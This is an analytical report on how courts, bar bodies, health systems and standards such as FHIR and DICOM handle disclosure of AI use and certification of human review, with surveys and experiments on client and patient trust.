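Illinois shares Florida's view but hasn't made it binding. According to National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could*, the state's supreme court advised judges not to require disclosure because it considered the professional conduct rules sufficient. Several Illinois judges require disclosure anyway, so lawyers there may finish a draft before they learn who their judge is and which rules apply.

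### Verifying without a statement

Other courts require filers to check AI output but not to certify that they have done so. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's state judges require lawyers and unrepresented filers to independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence produced by generative AI. Filers who don't comply could lose the whole case. Law360's summary mentions no AI-use notice or signed certificate. The federal court for the Eastern District of Texas planned to impose a similar duty on all litigants, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*.

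Connecticut's mention of evidence matters because AI can invent facts as well as cases. KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT* reports that a New Mexico defense lawyer appealed a murder conviction with a brief containing police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT had made up. The state's supreme court fined the lawyer $5,000, according to Law360's *New Mexico Atty Hit With $5K Fine For Bot-Tainted Brief*. A certification limited to legal authorities could have been true of that brief, but Wang's and Palk's orders would have covered the testimony because both require a check of whatever the AI drafted.

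England also relies on a duty to verify. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, decided in June 2025, the High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. In a May 2024 notice, the Federal Court of Canada instead required a declaration at the start of a document containing AI-generated content. It urged the parties to verify that content but did not require them to certify that they had, so a judge would learn from the declaration that AI was involved but not whether anyone had checked its work.

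### The Tenth Circuit's rule

Almost a year after *Moore*, the Tenth Circuit extended part of what it had demanded of one litigant to everyone. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that the court posted the rule on November 20, 2026 and will apply it from the start of 2027. Lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. If they don't comply, the court can:

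- treat the affected issue as waived, so that the party loses the argument;
- strike the document;
- dismiss the appeal or affirm the decision below;
- impose a fine or make the party pay some of the opponent's legal fees.

Losing the issue is probably the most fitting of these, because the court can discard an argument that relies on an invented case and still decide the others.

The September proposal was more detailed. It applied to documents prepared with AI, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. A person would have had to check that the authorities existed, that the quotations were correct, that the citations and legal analysis were reliable, and that the document met procedural and ethical requirements. Henderson's account of the final rule mentions only authorities and quotations.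 If the court did drop legal analysis, which depends on judgment, it kept the part that others can easily test.

Henderson also describes the rule as applying to filings that use AI. If so, the certificate also serves as notice of AI use, because only people who used AI need to sign one.

| Rule | Does the filing reveal AI use? | Who must have checked | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Wang, Colorado | Yes, and non-use as well | The filer or another human | AI-drafted language; the existence of all citations |
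| Judge Palk, Oklahoma | Yes, with the tool's name | The lawyer or unrepresented party | Everything the AI drafted, including citations |
| Florida Rule 2.515 | No | Not specified, but the signer must have read the document | Legal authorities |
| Connecticut | Apparently not | The filer | AI-generated citations, authorities and evidence |
| Tenth Circuit, from 2027 | Apparently, by implication | A human | Cited authorities and quotations |

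### The Fifth Circuit and the national rules

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, nearly adopted such a rule first. Under its proposal, reproduced in Strench (2023), filers would have certified either that they had used no generative AI in drafting or that all generated text, including citations and legal analysis, had been "reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human". The court could have struck the document or imposed sanctions for a material misrepresentation.

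The court dropped the plan in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough, according to InternetUA. Two years later, the Tenth Circuit's clerk, Christopher Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings, but that his court kept seeing AI-assisted documents that nobody had checked. Both sides accept the duty but disagree about whether restating it helps. The objectors could fairly reply that people who ignore the existing duty may also ignore a new one, and that courts should punish breaches of the existing duty more often.

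Attempts at national rules have stalled. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* lists concerns about the burden on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking compared with the technology, and the difficulty of defining AI. The difficulty of definition complicates any rule that applies only when AI is used, because legal databases and word processors now have generative features, and a lawyer may not know whether a suggested sentence came from one. Florida avoids this problem by not mentioning AI in its rule. One national proposal, Federal Rule of Evidence 707, would test AI-generated evidence by the standard that judges apply to expert witnesses. It covers evidence, not briefs, so it would leave certification to individual courts.

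### Whether certification reduces invented citations

There is no good evidence yet that certification works. Damien Charlotin, a French data consultant, tracks court cases around the world that involve hallucinated citations. Henderson reports that Charlotin found fewer such cases in 2026, and attributes the fall to greater awareness of hallucinations and to better language models. Court rules are not part of that explanation, although having to sign a certificate presumably helps make lawyers aware of the problem.

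The decline is not evidence of what the rules achieved. Models improved at the same time for filers in all courts, whether or not the court required certification. The Tenth Circuit's rule has not taken effect, so it explains none of the decline. The worldwide total also combines courts that require disclosure, courts that forbid judges to require it, and courts with no AI rule.

The count is also limited to cases in which a judge or an opponent noticed the false citation and the court mentioned it. A new rule might make judges look harder, raising the count even as the number of invented citations falls. Or judges might become so used to the problem that they strike bad briefs without writing about it.

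The number of filings has also changed. Lawyer Ex Machina's *Risk-adverse* (2026) describes a working paper by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, which found that more people have brought federal cases without a lawyer since generative AI arrived, and that they file more documents in each case. If that is also true elsewhere, the rate of invented citations per filing has fallen further than Charlotin's count suggests, but we still wouldn't know how much of the fall was due to the rules and how much to the software.

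Florida might offer a better test. Before June 15, 2026, some of its circuits had disclosure and certification orders and others did not. On that day, all of them moved to the same rule. A researcher could take a random sample of filings from before and after the change, look up every citation, and compare the errors in the two groups of circuits. The results would not depend on judges noticing the errors.

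Until someone does this, the argument for certification rests on how it should work. It reminds people to check just before they file, which may matter most for those without a lawyer, who may never have heard of Rule 11. It also makes punishment simpler, because a court can more easily show that a certificate was false than that an inquiry was unreasonable. Moore's reply is a reason for caution, because she had a direct order from three judges, a list of the cases they doubted and a warning about sanctions, and still sent them another case that did not exist.

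## Telling legal clients, and what is known about their trust

Court certifications protect judges and opponents more than the client who paid for the filing, and much legal work never reaches a court. Someone who asks a lawyer how to get out of a contract gets a memo whose citations no judge or opposing lawyer will check. Professional ethics rules mostly determine whether the lawyer must tell that client that AI was used or who checked its output.

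### The duties of competence, communication and supervision

The American Bar Association, the largest national association of US lawyers, publishes model rules of conduct that states adopt in their own versions. The duty of competence requires legal knowledge, skill and thoroughness. The duty of communication requires lawyers to keep clients reasonably informed, answer their reasonable questions, and explain enough for them to make decisions. Lawyers must also supervise junior lawyers and nonlawyer assistants, and ethics committees generally treat AI tools like nonlawyer assistants.

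The association applied these duties to AI in Formal Opinion 512, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024). The opinion is advisory, but state bars often follow such opinions. Under it, lawyers should understand what a tool can and cannot do, and check its output as closely as the tool and the task require, which may not mean reading everything. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found the summaries accurate does not have to read every contract in a large set. Labeling all the summaries "checked by a lawyer" would then be misleading, because the lawyer checked only the sample.

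Whether the client must be told depends on the circumstances:

| Situation | What Opinion 512 expects |
|---|---|
| The client asks whether the lawyer used AI | A truthful answer |
| The client's own terms require disclosure | Disclosure |
| The lawyer wants to enter the client's information into a tool that learns from it | Informed consent beforehand |
| AI output will influence a significant decision, such as whether to settle | Consultation with the client |
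| AI use affects the basis or reasonableness of the fee | Consultation with the client |
| The client hired the lawyer for personal skill and judgment | Disclosure, if using AI would defeat the client's reasonable expectations |
| The lawyer uses AI for ideas and enters no client information | No consent |

For consent to be informed, the lawyer must explain why the tool is useful, what information it will receive and how that information could hurt the client. A standard paragraph in the engagement letter, which sets the terms of the lawyer's work, is not enough.

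The ethics committee thought a client facing a significant decision would want to know whether the lawyer was exercising independent judgment or deferring to the tool, and this reasoning comes close to requiring the lawyer to tell them. But the opinion doesn't require a lawyer who checked the output to mention it, so a client who is told nothing has to assume that the lawyer did the job properly. The client is still better protected than a patient under California's AB 3030, because a lawyer's review doesn't remove the other reasons for disclosure, such as the use of confidential information or an inflated fee.

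### New York's 2026 guidelines

The most recent detailed text is the New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the association's House of Delegates approved on October 31, 2026. The 96-page document contains 20 guidelines. Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) notes that they offer guidance on existing duties and do not amend the state's conduct rules.

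The guidelines separate checking AI-assisted work from telling clients about it. Guideline 3A covers diligence and verification, while 4A covers communication, disclosure and consent. Court submissions have their own guideline, and five more cover supervision, including one on AI agents that can act for a lawyer. None of the 20 titles refers to telling the client that a lawyer checked the work, so any such duty would most naturally fall under 4A. The accompanying commentary has about nineteen pages on competence and twelve on supervision, but less than one on communication. Length is a crude measure of importance, though it suggests that the committee put more effort into how lawyers should check AI than into what clients should be told about it.

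Two articles give different accounts of whether New York's earlier advice makes disclosure a duty. Alexander (2024), in the New York State Bar Association's own news item, *New York State Bar Association Warns That AI Must Not Compromise Attorney-Client*, said the association's 2024 report advised lawyers to tell clients when they use AI in their cases. Esquire Solutions' *New York's Legal Leaders Issue AI Ethics Guidelines* said the same report did not require disclosure or consent, unlike guidance from California and Florida. Both could be right, since a bar association can recommend disclosure without requiring it.

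Other bar bodies emphasize different reasons for telling clients. The Alabama State Bar wants lawyers to be open about AI so that they do not inflate their bills, according to Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates that state's lawyers, offers a sample notice of AI practices for engagement materials or a firm's website. An article from the State Bar of Michigan comes closest to recommending a statement of human authority. It advises lawyers to stress to clients that they and their team will still review any AI output. But the article presents this as a way to put clients at ease, and a lawyer could say it at the first meeting, before there is any output to review.

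Some bodies are more concerned with which tasks a lawyer may hand over to AI. Under a proposed Florida Bar opinion, AI agents would never take depositions, negotiate claims or do other work that requires a lawyer's own judgment (Robert, 2026, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*). A New York City Bar committee wants a national framework in the model rules, based on the principle that AI cannot replace professional legal judgment (Law360, *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*). California's ethics committee has so far preferred smaller changes. In March 2026 it approved draft amendments to the comments on six existing rules, including those on communication and supervision (State Bar of California, *Agenda Item 6.3*).

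### A contract memo, from engagement letter to bill

Suppose a bakery owner asks a law firm whether she can end a five-year flour contract early. The firm's AI tool drafts a memo concluding that she can leave on 90 days' notice. An associate, J. Lee, compares the draft with the file and finds a later amendment that lengthened the notice period to 180 days. Lee corrects the memo and reads the four cases it cites, and M. Cole, a partner, approves it. The firm could tell the client about this in three places:

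| Document | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Engagement letter | "We use an AI tool to help draft memos. It will process your contract but will not learn from it. A lawyer checks every AI draft before we advise you. Please tell us if you would rather we did not use it." |
| Memo | "AI produced the first draft. J. Lee compared it with your contract and the 2025 amendment, and read the four cases cited. I approved this advice and am responsible for it. M. Cole, partner" |
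| Bill | "J. Lee: preparing AI draft, 0.25 hours; checking and correcting it, 1.75 hours; $600. M. Cole: reviewing memo, 0.2 hours; $100. Total: $700." |

Opinion 512 would probably require the firm to discuss the AI with the owner, because the memo will influence whether she ends the contract. The firm might reply that Lee reached an independent view and did not defer to the tool. The opinion does not require the firm to include the sentence about what Lee compared, which is the most useful one for the owner. In the engagement letter, the firm can only promise a check, but in the memo it can tell her that someone read the amendment. If she knows of a second amendment, she can then see that Lee missed it.

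Opinion 512 lets lawyers who charge by the hour bill only for the time they spend, including time spent checking the draft. If Lee would have needed six hours to write the memo without AI, the firm cannot bill for the four hours that AI saved. The New York guidelines also bar lawyers from billing for time saved by AI, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*.

The bill also gives the owner some evidence of how thorough the review was, which a patient almost never gets. Six minutes for checking a ten-page memo would suggest a nominal review. This evidence is far from perfect because lawyers record their own time, and a fixed-fee bill doesn't provide it. Fixed fees are now the dominant pricing model in the UK and Ireland, according to a 2026 survey by the legal software company Clio, reported in the Law Gazette.

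### What clients hear and what they want

Clio surveyed more than 500 legal professionals and 500 members of the public. It found that 89% of the professionals used AI and that 81% of firms said they told clients about it at least occasionally, but only 7% of clients recalled their lawyer telling them. The gap may arise partly because a firm that told one client in fifty could count as disclosing "occasionally", and because some clients will have forgotten or never read a line in an engagement letter. A notice that clients do not remember is unlikely to have helped them much.

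Surveys suggest that clients want to be told about both AI use and human oversight. In Censuswide's poll, *The State of Client Trust in AI-Enabled Legal Services*, 83% wanted total transparency about AI use. The most common worry was a lack of human oversight (49%), ahead of AI making mistakes (40%). Censuswide sells polling and wrote its summary for marketing teams, so these numbers deserve some caution. *LSB Public Panel AI Powered Legal Services* (2026), research for the Legal Services Board, which oversees legal regulators in England and Wales, found similar concerns. Participants wanted a minimum guarantee of accuracy and no consequential action without their informed consent. They also worried that nobody would take responsibility if something went wrong.

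For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues surveyed 488 people in Germany about the risks and benefits of AI that gives legal advice or settles disputes. The scenarios replaced the lawyer or judge with AI, so the answers are weak evidence of how people see a lawyer who uses AI and checks its output.

### Experiments on trust in legal advice

Laypeople may prefer AI's legal advice when they don't know who wrote it. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024, presented at a 2025 conference) reports three experiments that tested this with 288 UK residents recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Each participant read 18 short cases about traffic, planning or property law. ChatGPT-4o wrote half of the answers each participant saw, and lawyers wrote the other half. In the first two experiments, participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident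 they would feel acting on each answer.

| Experiment | Participants | AI advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When a label identified the writer as "an LLM" (a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT) or "a lawyer", the difference was no longer statistically significant. People who saw the labels rated both kinds of advice higher than people who did not, but the increase was larger for the lawyers' advice. This is consistent with the idea that labelling advice as a lawyer's adds some trust. The evidence is thin, though, because the groups were small and, by the researchers' own measure, support for a label effect was only "anecdotal". In the third experiment, another 110 people guessed who had written each answer. They did slightly better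 than chance, with a 59% probability of ranking a lawyer's answer as more lawyer-like than one from ChatGPT.

The preference for AI may have had more to do with how the answers were written than with the quality of the advice. The lawyers' answers averaged 170 words and ChatGPT's 124, and ChatGPT's language was more complex, which participants may have mistaken for quality. Only three lawyers took part, all unpaid, and one was a co-author of the study. Schneiders and colleagues did not test whether any of the advice was correct. In one case, a council had rejected a homeowner's colored metal fence. ChatGPT advised complying with the council, while the lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits generally didn't need planning permission, whatever its color or material, except in places such as conservation areas.

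Warnings about AI may not make people much more careful. *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton senior thesis, randomly assigned more than 900 people to see a weak, medium or strong warning, a marketing claim, or neither before they asked a chatbot about a legal scenario. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust, although the stronger ones had modest, inconclusive effects. About a fifth of participants had already used a chatbot for legal advice, and most of them had acted on it.

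A professional who admits to using AI may lose more trust than a chatbot with a warning. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with about 5,000 participants, in which people consistently trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less, for example. Schilke and Reimann's explanation, as summarized in *LLM or Human?* (2026), is that people see AI-assisted work as less legitimate. If lawyers lose trust in the same way, they have a commercial reason not to disclose AI use. Stating that a lawyer checked the work might recover some of that trust, but none of these experiments tested this.

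### No results for "reviewed by a lawyer"

There appear to be no published results on whether telling legal clients that a lawyer reviewed AI output changes their trust, and no experiments on AI disclosure with real clients with a case at stake. *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) studied lawyers' preferences, not clients'.

The closest attempt is Tang's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Legal Decision-Making*, a student project at Bowdoin College. Tang randomly assigned 356 Prolific participants to read a legal case summary with one of four introductions. The introductions described the work as human-only, AI-assisted with no further detail, AI-assisted with limited accuracy and no human oversight, or AI-assisted with human review. Tang then asked about trust, the firm's credibility and how much the service was worth. Tang has collected the data but has not reported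 results. Even a clear result would leave some doubt, because each group had only about 90 people, most had no legal background, and none was paying the firm.

Researchers have studied patients more, but their findings may not apply to legal clients. Many clients pay by the hour, so when they hear that AI wrote the first draft, they may think they got a discount or were overcharged, depending on the bill. They may also have wanted a particular lawyer's judgment, whereas a patient often gets whichever doctor is available. Companies whose own lawyers can check the memo would probably care more about exactly what the associate read than about being reassured. A tenant facing eviction can't check the memo and may rely on the lawyer's name much as a patient relies on Dr T's.

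Lawyers also tend to hedge, which could make careful review unpopular. The AI draft's answer to the bakery owner was simply 90 days. After checking, Lee might have had to write that the period is probably 180 days, unless the supplier broke the contract first. That advice is better, but people in an experiment could well feel less confident acting on it, even with a lawyer's name on it.

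## Recording the review and wording the notice

The law firm in the bakery example could tell its client what J. Lee had compared because somebody wrote that sentence by hand. A doctor who answers dozens of messages a day will probably leave the notice to software, which can fill in only what the clinic's systems have recorded. Those systems could record a lot about a review, but very little of it usually reaches the patient.

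### From draft to inbox

UC San Diego Health started a pilot of AI-drafted replies in April 2023 with Epic, which makes its record software, according to UC San Diego's *Study Reveals AI Enhances Physician-Patient Communication*. In the routine that UC San Diego's *Introducing Dr. Chatbot* describes, a physician reviews a generated reply, edits it if necessary, and approves it before sending. If Dr T's clinic works the same way, its systems could follow the potassium message at every step:

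| Step | What the clinic could record | What the patient sees |
|---|---|---|
| The tool writes a draft | The tool and its version, its instructions, the data it received, the draft itself | Nothing |
| Dr T opens the draft | The time, how long the draft stayed open, which parts of the chart Dr T opened | Nothing |
| Dr T edits or accepts it | Every change, or the fact that there were none | Nothing |
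| Dr T signs and sends it | The signer, the time, the final text | A new message from Dr T |
| The patient opens it | The time | The final text, and a notice if the clinic adds one |

Some of these entries are better evidence of a real review than others. If a draft was open for three seconds, that is strong evidence that Dr T did not check it, but ten minutes proves little, because Dr T may have been on the phone. An unchanged draft is also ambiguous, because Dr T may have checked it and found nothing to correct. For a patient on lisinopril, the most informative entry is the one showing whether Dr T opened the medication list, though opening the list doesn't show that Dr T noticed the drug.

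Comparing the draft with the final text can also miss the AI's influence. If Dr T discards the draft but remembers "two weeks" and types it into a fresh reply, the system will record the reply as written entirely by a human.

### The FHIR label and the Provenance record

Hospitals, laboratories and apps can exchange health data in a format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which divides a patient's record into units called resources, such as a test result or a care plan. HL7, the standards organization behind FHIR, is developing *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide to marking AI's part in such data. The guide is still a trial standard, and its text changes regularly.

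Under the guide, any resource that AI has produced or altered, even in part, must carry a label with the code AIAST, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". This label is a machine-readable notice of AI use, and it doesn't indicate how much the AI did or whether a clinician reviewed the output. A clinic can also label individual elements, so it could mark the advice to repeat the test as AI-generated and leave the laboratory's figure of 5.4 unmarked.

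The human review belongs in a Provenance record, a separate resource that describes where the data came from. It can identify the AI system, its instructions, the data it received and everyone else involved. HL7's full example lists an AI system as the author and a human as the verifier, so the format can record AI use and human review separately. But the Provenance record is optional, so a clinic that follows the guide can omit the doctor's review even though it must disclose the use of AI to other systems.

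HL7 nearly put the review in the label as well. The version it put to a ballot of its members included a code for content that a clinician "has reviewed and asserted" after an AI system reported it. The code would have been a very short statement of human authority that stayed attached to the data. HL7 has since removed it along with the guide's other experimental provenance codes. The removal has some merit, because software could have set the code automatically and it carried no name or time. A Provenance record that names Dr T is better evidence, if someone creates one.

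The review matters to the next reader because, as HL7 wrote in an earlier draft of the guide, people may be able to rely on AI results with less scrutiny if a human has verified them. In the same draft, HL7 left even the AI label optional, reasoning that labels might have adverse effects in some cases. Participants in the project then moved towards requiring the label. John Moehrke, who presented the guide at a meeting described in Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), argued that without a label, software would always have to look for a Provenance record.

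An entry can still be false. HL7 treats the entries as declarations by the system that produced the data, and leaves others to decide when anyone must report AI use. If a clinic's software lists whoever pressed "send" as the verifier, the record will be the same whether the review was careful or nominal.

The technical work seems manageable, at least on a small scale. Malte Sussdorff, a software engineer, told the same meeting that a German product using the guide was running in two practices with about ten doctors. The software turns speech into text, disguises the patient's identity, and has an AI suggest entries for the record. A doctor approves the entries before the system saves them with their Provenance. Sussdorff said connecting everything had taken about an hour of planning with an AI agent and a day of implementation. His team saves a separate record for the speech recognition because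 the guide doesn't yet explain how to document several AI systems working in sequence.

### An example record

A simplified record for the potassium message might contain the entries below. The details are invented, but the entries follow HL7's guide. The last column assumes the clinic has adopted UC San Diego's notice.

| Entry | In the clinic's record | On the patient's screen |
|---|---|---|
| Label | AI asserted | "Part of this message was generated automatically" |
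| Author | Drafting tool, version 3.2 | Nothing |
| Verifier | Dr T | "reviewed and edited by Dr T" |
| Data supplied | Today's potassium result; last year's result | Nothing |
| Instructions | Explain the result in plain language and suggest a next step | Nothing |
| Time of draft | May 12, 12:04 | Nothing |

HL7 recommends recording which data the AI was given, so that people can tell what it did and did not have to work with. Here the record does not include the medication list, so the tool could not have taken lisinopril into account. Dr T would benefit from seeing this before approving the draft, because it shows what a human needs to check.

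Even this record doesn't show how long Dr T spent on the draft or what Dr T changed, and the guide doesn't include either among the details to record. HL7's sample record, *Provenance AI Generated Lab Results*, gives one time for the start of the AI's activity and another, five minutes later, for the entry in the record. Those times don't show how long a human review took, so a clinic would have to keep that information in its own logs.

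Dr T's name can then get lost in several places on the way to the patient:

- The clinic may never create a Provenance record, since the label alone satisfies the guide.
- If the clinic does create one, it is stored apart from the message, and a hospital that receives the message has to search for it.
- One of the systems may use an older HL7 format, which the guide does not yet cover.
- The patient portal may display the text of the message and ignore everything attached to it.

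*AI use transparency in healthcare* (2025) suggests some remedies for storing Provenance separately from the data. The label can prompt the receiving system to search for the Provenance, the system can request both together, or the clinic can put the Provenance inside the resource so that they are sent together. The last option seems safest for a statement of human authority, because the receiver doesn't have to ask for it. A hospital or its supplier still has to program the portal separately.

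HL7 warns that a missing Provenance record doesn't mean AI was not involved. A missing record doesn't show that no doctor was involved either. But the label stays on a message after review, unlike California's notice, so a reviewed message doesn't look like one that a human wrote without AI.

### Verified reports in radiology

DICOM, the standard for storing and exchanging medical images, is stricter about recording who checked a report. Its structured reports, which hold findings in a form that software can read, must each carry a verification flag. DICOM (2026) defines the flag as UNVERIFIED if nobody has attested to the report, and VERIFIED if a person has done so and is "accountable for its content". A verified report must give that person's name, the organization they answer to, and the date and time of verification. Software may not mark an incomplete report as verified.

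Suppose the patient with high potassium has a kidney scan and AI writes the report. In DICOM, the radiologist who signs it is recorded as the verifying observer. DICOM also has a field for the author, which can be a person or a device, but that field is optional. A hospital could therefore send a properly verified report that never mentions AI. HL7's guide instead requires a record of the AI's involvement and makes the record of human review optional. Under either standard, a hospital that wanted to record both would have to fill in an optional field.

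DICOM also distinguishes the verifying observer from an attestor, and one person cannot fill both roles in the same report. The attestor could presumably be a trainee who confirms the findings before a senior radiologist takes responsibility. The standard allows the author and the verifier to be the same person, which makes sense for a radiologist who writes a report alone.

Under the rule on earlier documents, a report that includes content from another structured report, changed or unchanged, must refer to that report. If a hospital saved the AI's draft as an unverified report, the signed version would therefore link back to it, and anyone with access could compare the two. If the software instead puts its text straight into the radiologist's report, there is no earlier document to compare.

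In DICOM, marking a report "verified" records who is responsible for it. The organization must have authorized the verifier, which is not quite the same as the verifier being licensed, and DICOM has no required field for how they checked the report. A radiologist who signs after a glance has verified the report in DICOM's sense and is accountable for any mistake in it.

### What health systems tell patients

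Pinder (2024) quoted a *New York Times* article in which officials at several health systems that used Epic's drafting tool acknowledged that they did not tell patients about it.

UC San Diego Health has the fullest notice on individual messages because it names the physician who reviewed and edited the reply, according to the text quoted in Becker's Hospital Review. California's AB 3030 would not require this notice, since a licensed provider has reviewed the message. Rethinking Clinical Trials, a website on medical research, describes a study in which edited AI drafts carried only the first half of that notice, "Part of this message was generated automatically." It did not mention that a clinician had edited the text.

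Scripps Health's *Scripps Tests New AI Tool for Physician-Patient Communications* told the public that AI drafts "must always be reviewed". This is a rule for staff, and a patient still has to trust that they followed it for a particular message. UI Health's *Automatically Generated Messages in MyChart*, a web page about its patient portal, tells patients that the organization is exploring AI "in a safe and controlled manner", which could describe almost any arrangement, whether or not a doctor is involved.

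The verbs in such notices commit the signer to different things:

| Verb | What it commits Dr T to | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | Nothing | Dr T typed the whole message |
| Drafted | Very little, though it suggests that a person finished the text | The system sent the draft by itself |
| Reviewed | Having read the message | Dr T never opened it |
| Edited | Having changed something | The draft and the sent text are identical |
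| Approved | Having decided that it could go out | The system sent it without Dr T's decision |

"Edited" is the easiest of these words to get wrong. If UC San Diego's software adds "reviewed and edited" to a draft that the physician accepted unchanged, the notice is false, even if the physician checked every word. This could happen because UC San Diego describes editing as optional. Software could compare the draft with the sent text and add "edited" only when they differ. A clinic that can't do this should leave "edited" out.

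"Approved" seems weaker than "reviewed" because people can approve things they haven't read. But unlike "reviewed", it implies that Dr T accepts the advice to wait two weeks, which helps the patient on lisinopril. A notice with both verbs would cover the reading and the decision, and both can be accurate even if Dr T changed nothing.

The rest of UC San Diego's wording has weaknesses too. "Generated automatically" doesn't mention AI, and a patient might take it to mean a standard template of the kind that clinics have used for years. "Part of this message" is honest, but the patient would want to know whether the part was the greeting or the medical advice. A clinic could be more specific without writing much more:

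> AI drafted this message. Dr T checked it against your blood test and medication list, and approved it.

This wording specifies what Dr T compared, so the patient can tell whether the check included the lisinopril. It is also riskier for the clinic. Software should add the middle part only if Dr T has confirmed that check for this message, and if Dr T must tick a confirmation box forty times a day, ticking it will soon become a habit. Without such a confirmation, "Dr T read and approved it" is a weaker claim and more likely to be true.

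### One notice at registration or one on each message

A clinic could instead tell patients about AI once, on the forms for a first visit or on a page like UI Health's. A general notice can explain what the tools do, it covers software that never produces a message, and it doesn't interrupt anyone who only wants a test result. The clinic can also use it to tell patients how to opt out before AI has handled anything of theirs, whereas a notice on a finished message comes too late for that.

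A general notice can only promise human review, though, like the law firm's engagement letter to the bakery owner. It also can't name the reviewer, because nobody knows in January who will answer a message in May. Patients may have forgotten the notice by then.

A notice on each message can describe something that has already happened, but patients have little reason to keep reading it if it is always the same. They would have more reason if the wording changed depending on what the clinician did.

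The German product suggests a way to keep the notice short without losing the detail. Sussdorff was adding a small "AI assisted" marker beside each affected entry, which opens the full Provenance record when clicked. His marker is for a web application that displays the record. A patient portal could use "Approved by Dr T" in the same way, with a click showing the time of the review and the data the AI had received. Most patients would never click, but a worried relative or the next doctor might. The general notice would still be useful for explaining what the marker means.

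### When somebody disputes the review

Suppose the patient's potassium rises dangerously before the second test, and a lawyer asks what "reviewed by Dr T" meant. If the clinic's log shows that Dr T opened the medication list and spent three minutes on the message, Dr T has a reasonable answer, even if the decision was wrong. If it shows only four seconds, the notice was misleading. If the clinic kept no log, the answer depends on what Dr T can remember about one message among thousands. A marked-up draft and a search history would similarly help a lawyer whose certification a judge doubts.

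Federal prosecutors will now ask companies about records of this kind. On December 3, 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on evaluating compliance programs (a company's internal arrangements for obeying the law) at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The memorandum calls the technology "Super Intelligence", but Robinson (2026) explains in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that it relies on a statutory definition of AI broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools. That definition would probably cover a program that drafts messages to patients.

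Prosecutors are to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people told the AI to do, what they decided and did themselves, what warnings there were, and how the system behaved. Robinson reports that the questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began. For the potassium message, that could mean combining records from the hospital, the maker of the record software and the company that runs the AI model.

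The memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*) and does not require any particular recordkeeping procedure. A hospital that keeps no log of its reviews has not broken a rule in the memorandum, but it may find it harder to persuade a prosecutor that its controls worked.

The guidance also concerns corporate wrongdoing and does not govern the licensing boards and malpractice courts that would hear most disputes over a patient message. It is most likely to apply to medicine through billing. According to Robinson, a footnote adds that the department can use the False Claims Act, a civil law against defrauding the government. A hospital that billed Medicare for physician reviews that never took place might face a claim under that law, and the logs would then be central to the case.

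Two points in the memorandum apply beyond criminal cases. Smalley quotes its warning that technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" do not by themselves show that controls are effective. By the same reasoning, a policy that clinicians must review every draft is poor evidence that they did. The memorandum also gives zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should test for reasonableness. Under this arrangement, the AI model's supplier does not store users' inputs or the model's outputs, with some exceptions. A hospital may have a good reason to choose it, because the data are private, but it then needs to keep its own copy of the draft, or nobody will be able to show what Dr T was asked to approve.

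Some clinics will see detailed logs as a liability because logs that help defend careful doctors can also be used as evidence of carelessness. The memorandum gives them a modest reason to keep logs anyway, since prosecutors may treat a company more favorably if it detected a problem early enough to correct and report it. A clinic that checked its logs each month could find a doctor who clears forty drafts in ten minutes, and either give that doctor more time or stop describing the messages as reviewed.

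## What mentioning AI does to patients' trust

A clinic that keeps good records of its reviews still has to decide whether to tell patients about AI. UC San Diego Health's committee worried that its notice might alarm people, and clinics that don't mention AI presumably have the same worry. Experiments suggest that mentioning AI lowers trust, though usually not by much. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people judging imaginary doctors.

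### How a label experiment works

Suppose a clinic finds that patients are less satisfied with messages marked "Written by AI" than with messages from Dr T. The notice may have put them off, or the AI may have written worse messages. The clinic can't tell which, because the text and the notice changed together.

A label experiment separates the two by showing people the same content under different stated sources. For the potassium message, researchers would need one version by Dr T and one by the AI tool, and would assign readers at random to four groups:

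| | Notice: "Written by Dr T" | Notice: "Written by AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Dr T's text | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| The AI's text | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Groups 1 and 2 read identical text, so any difference between them beyond chance comes from the notice. Any such difference between groups 1 and 3, which see the same notice, comes from the text. Researchers often add groups that see no notice, to learn what readers assume without one. Groups 2 and 3 get a false notice, which is one reason to use imaginary messages, since a clinic shouldn't tell real patients that a doctor wrote something the doctor didn't write.

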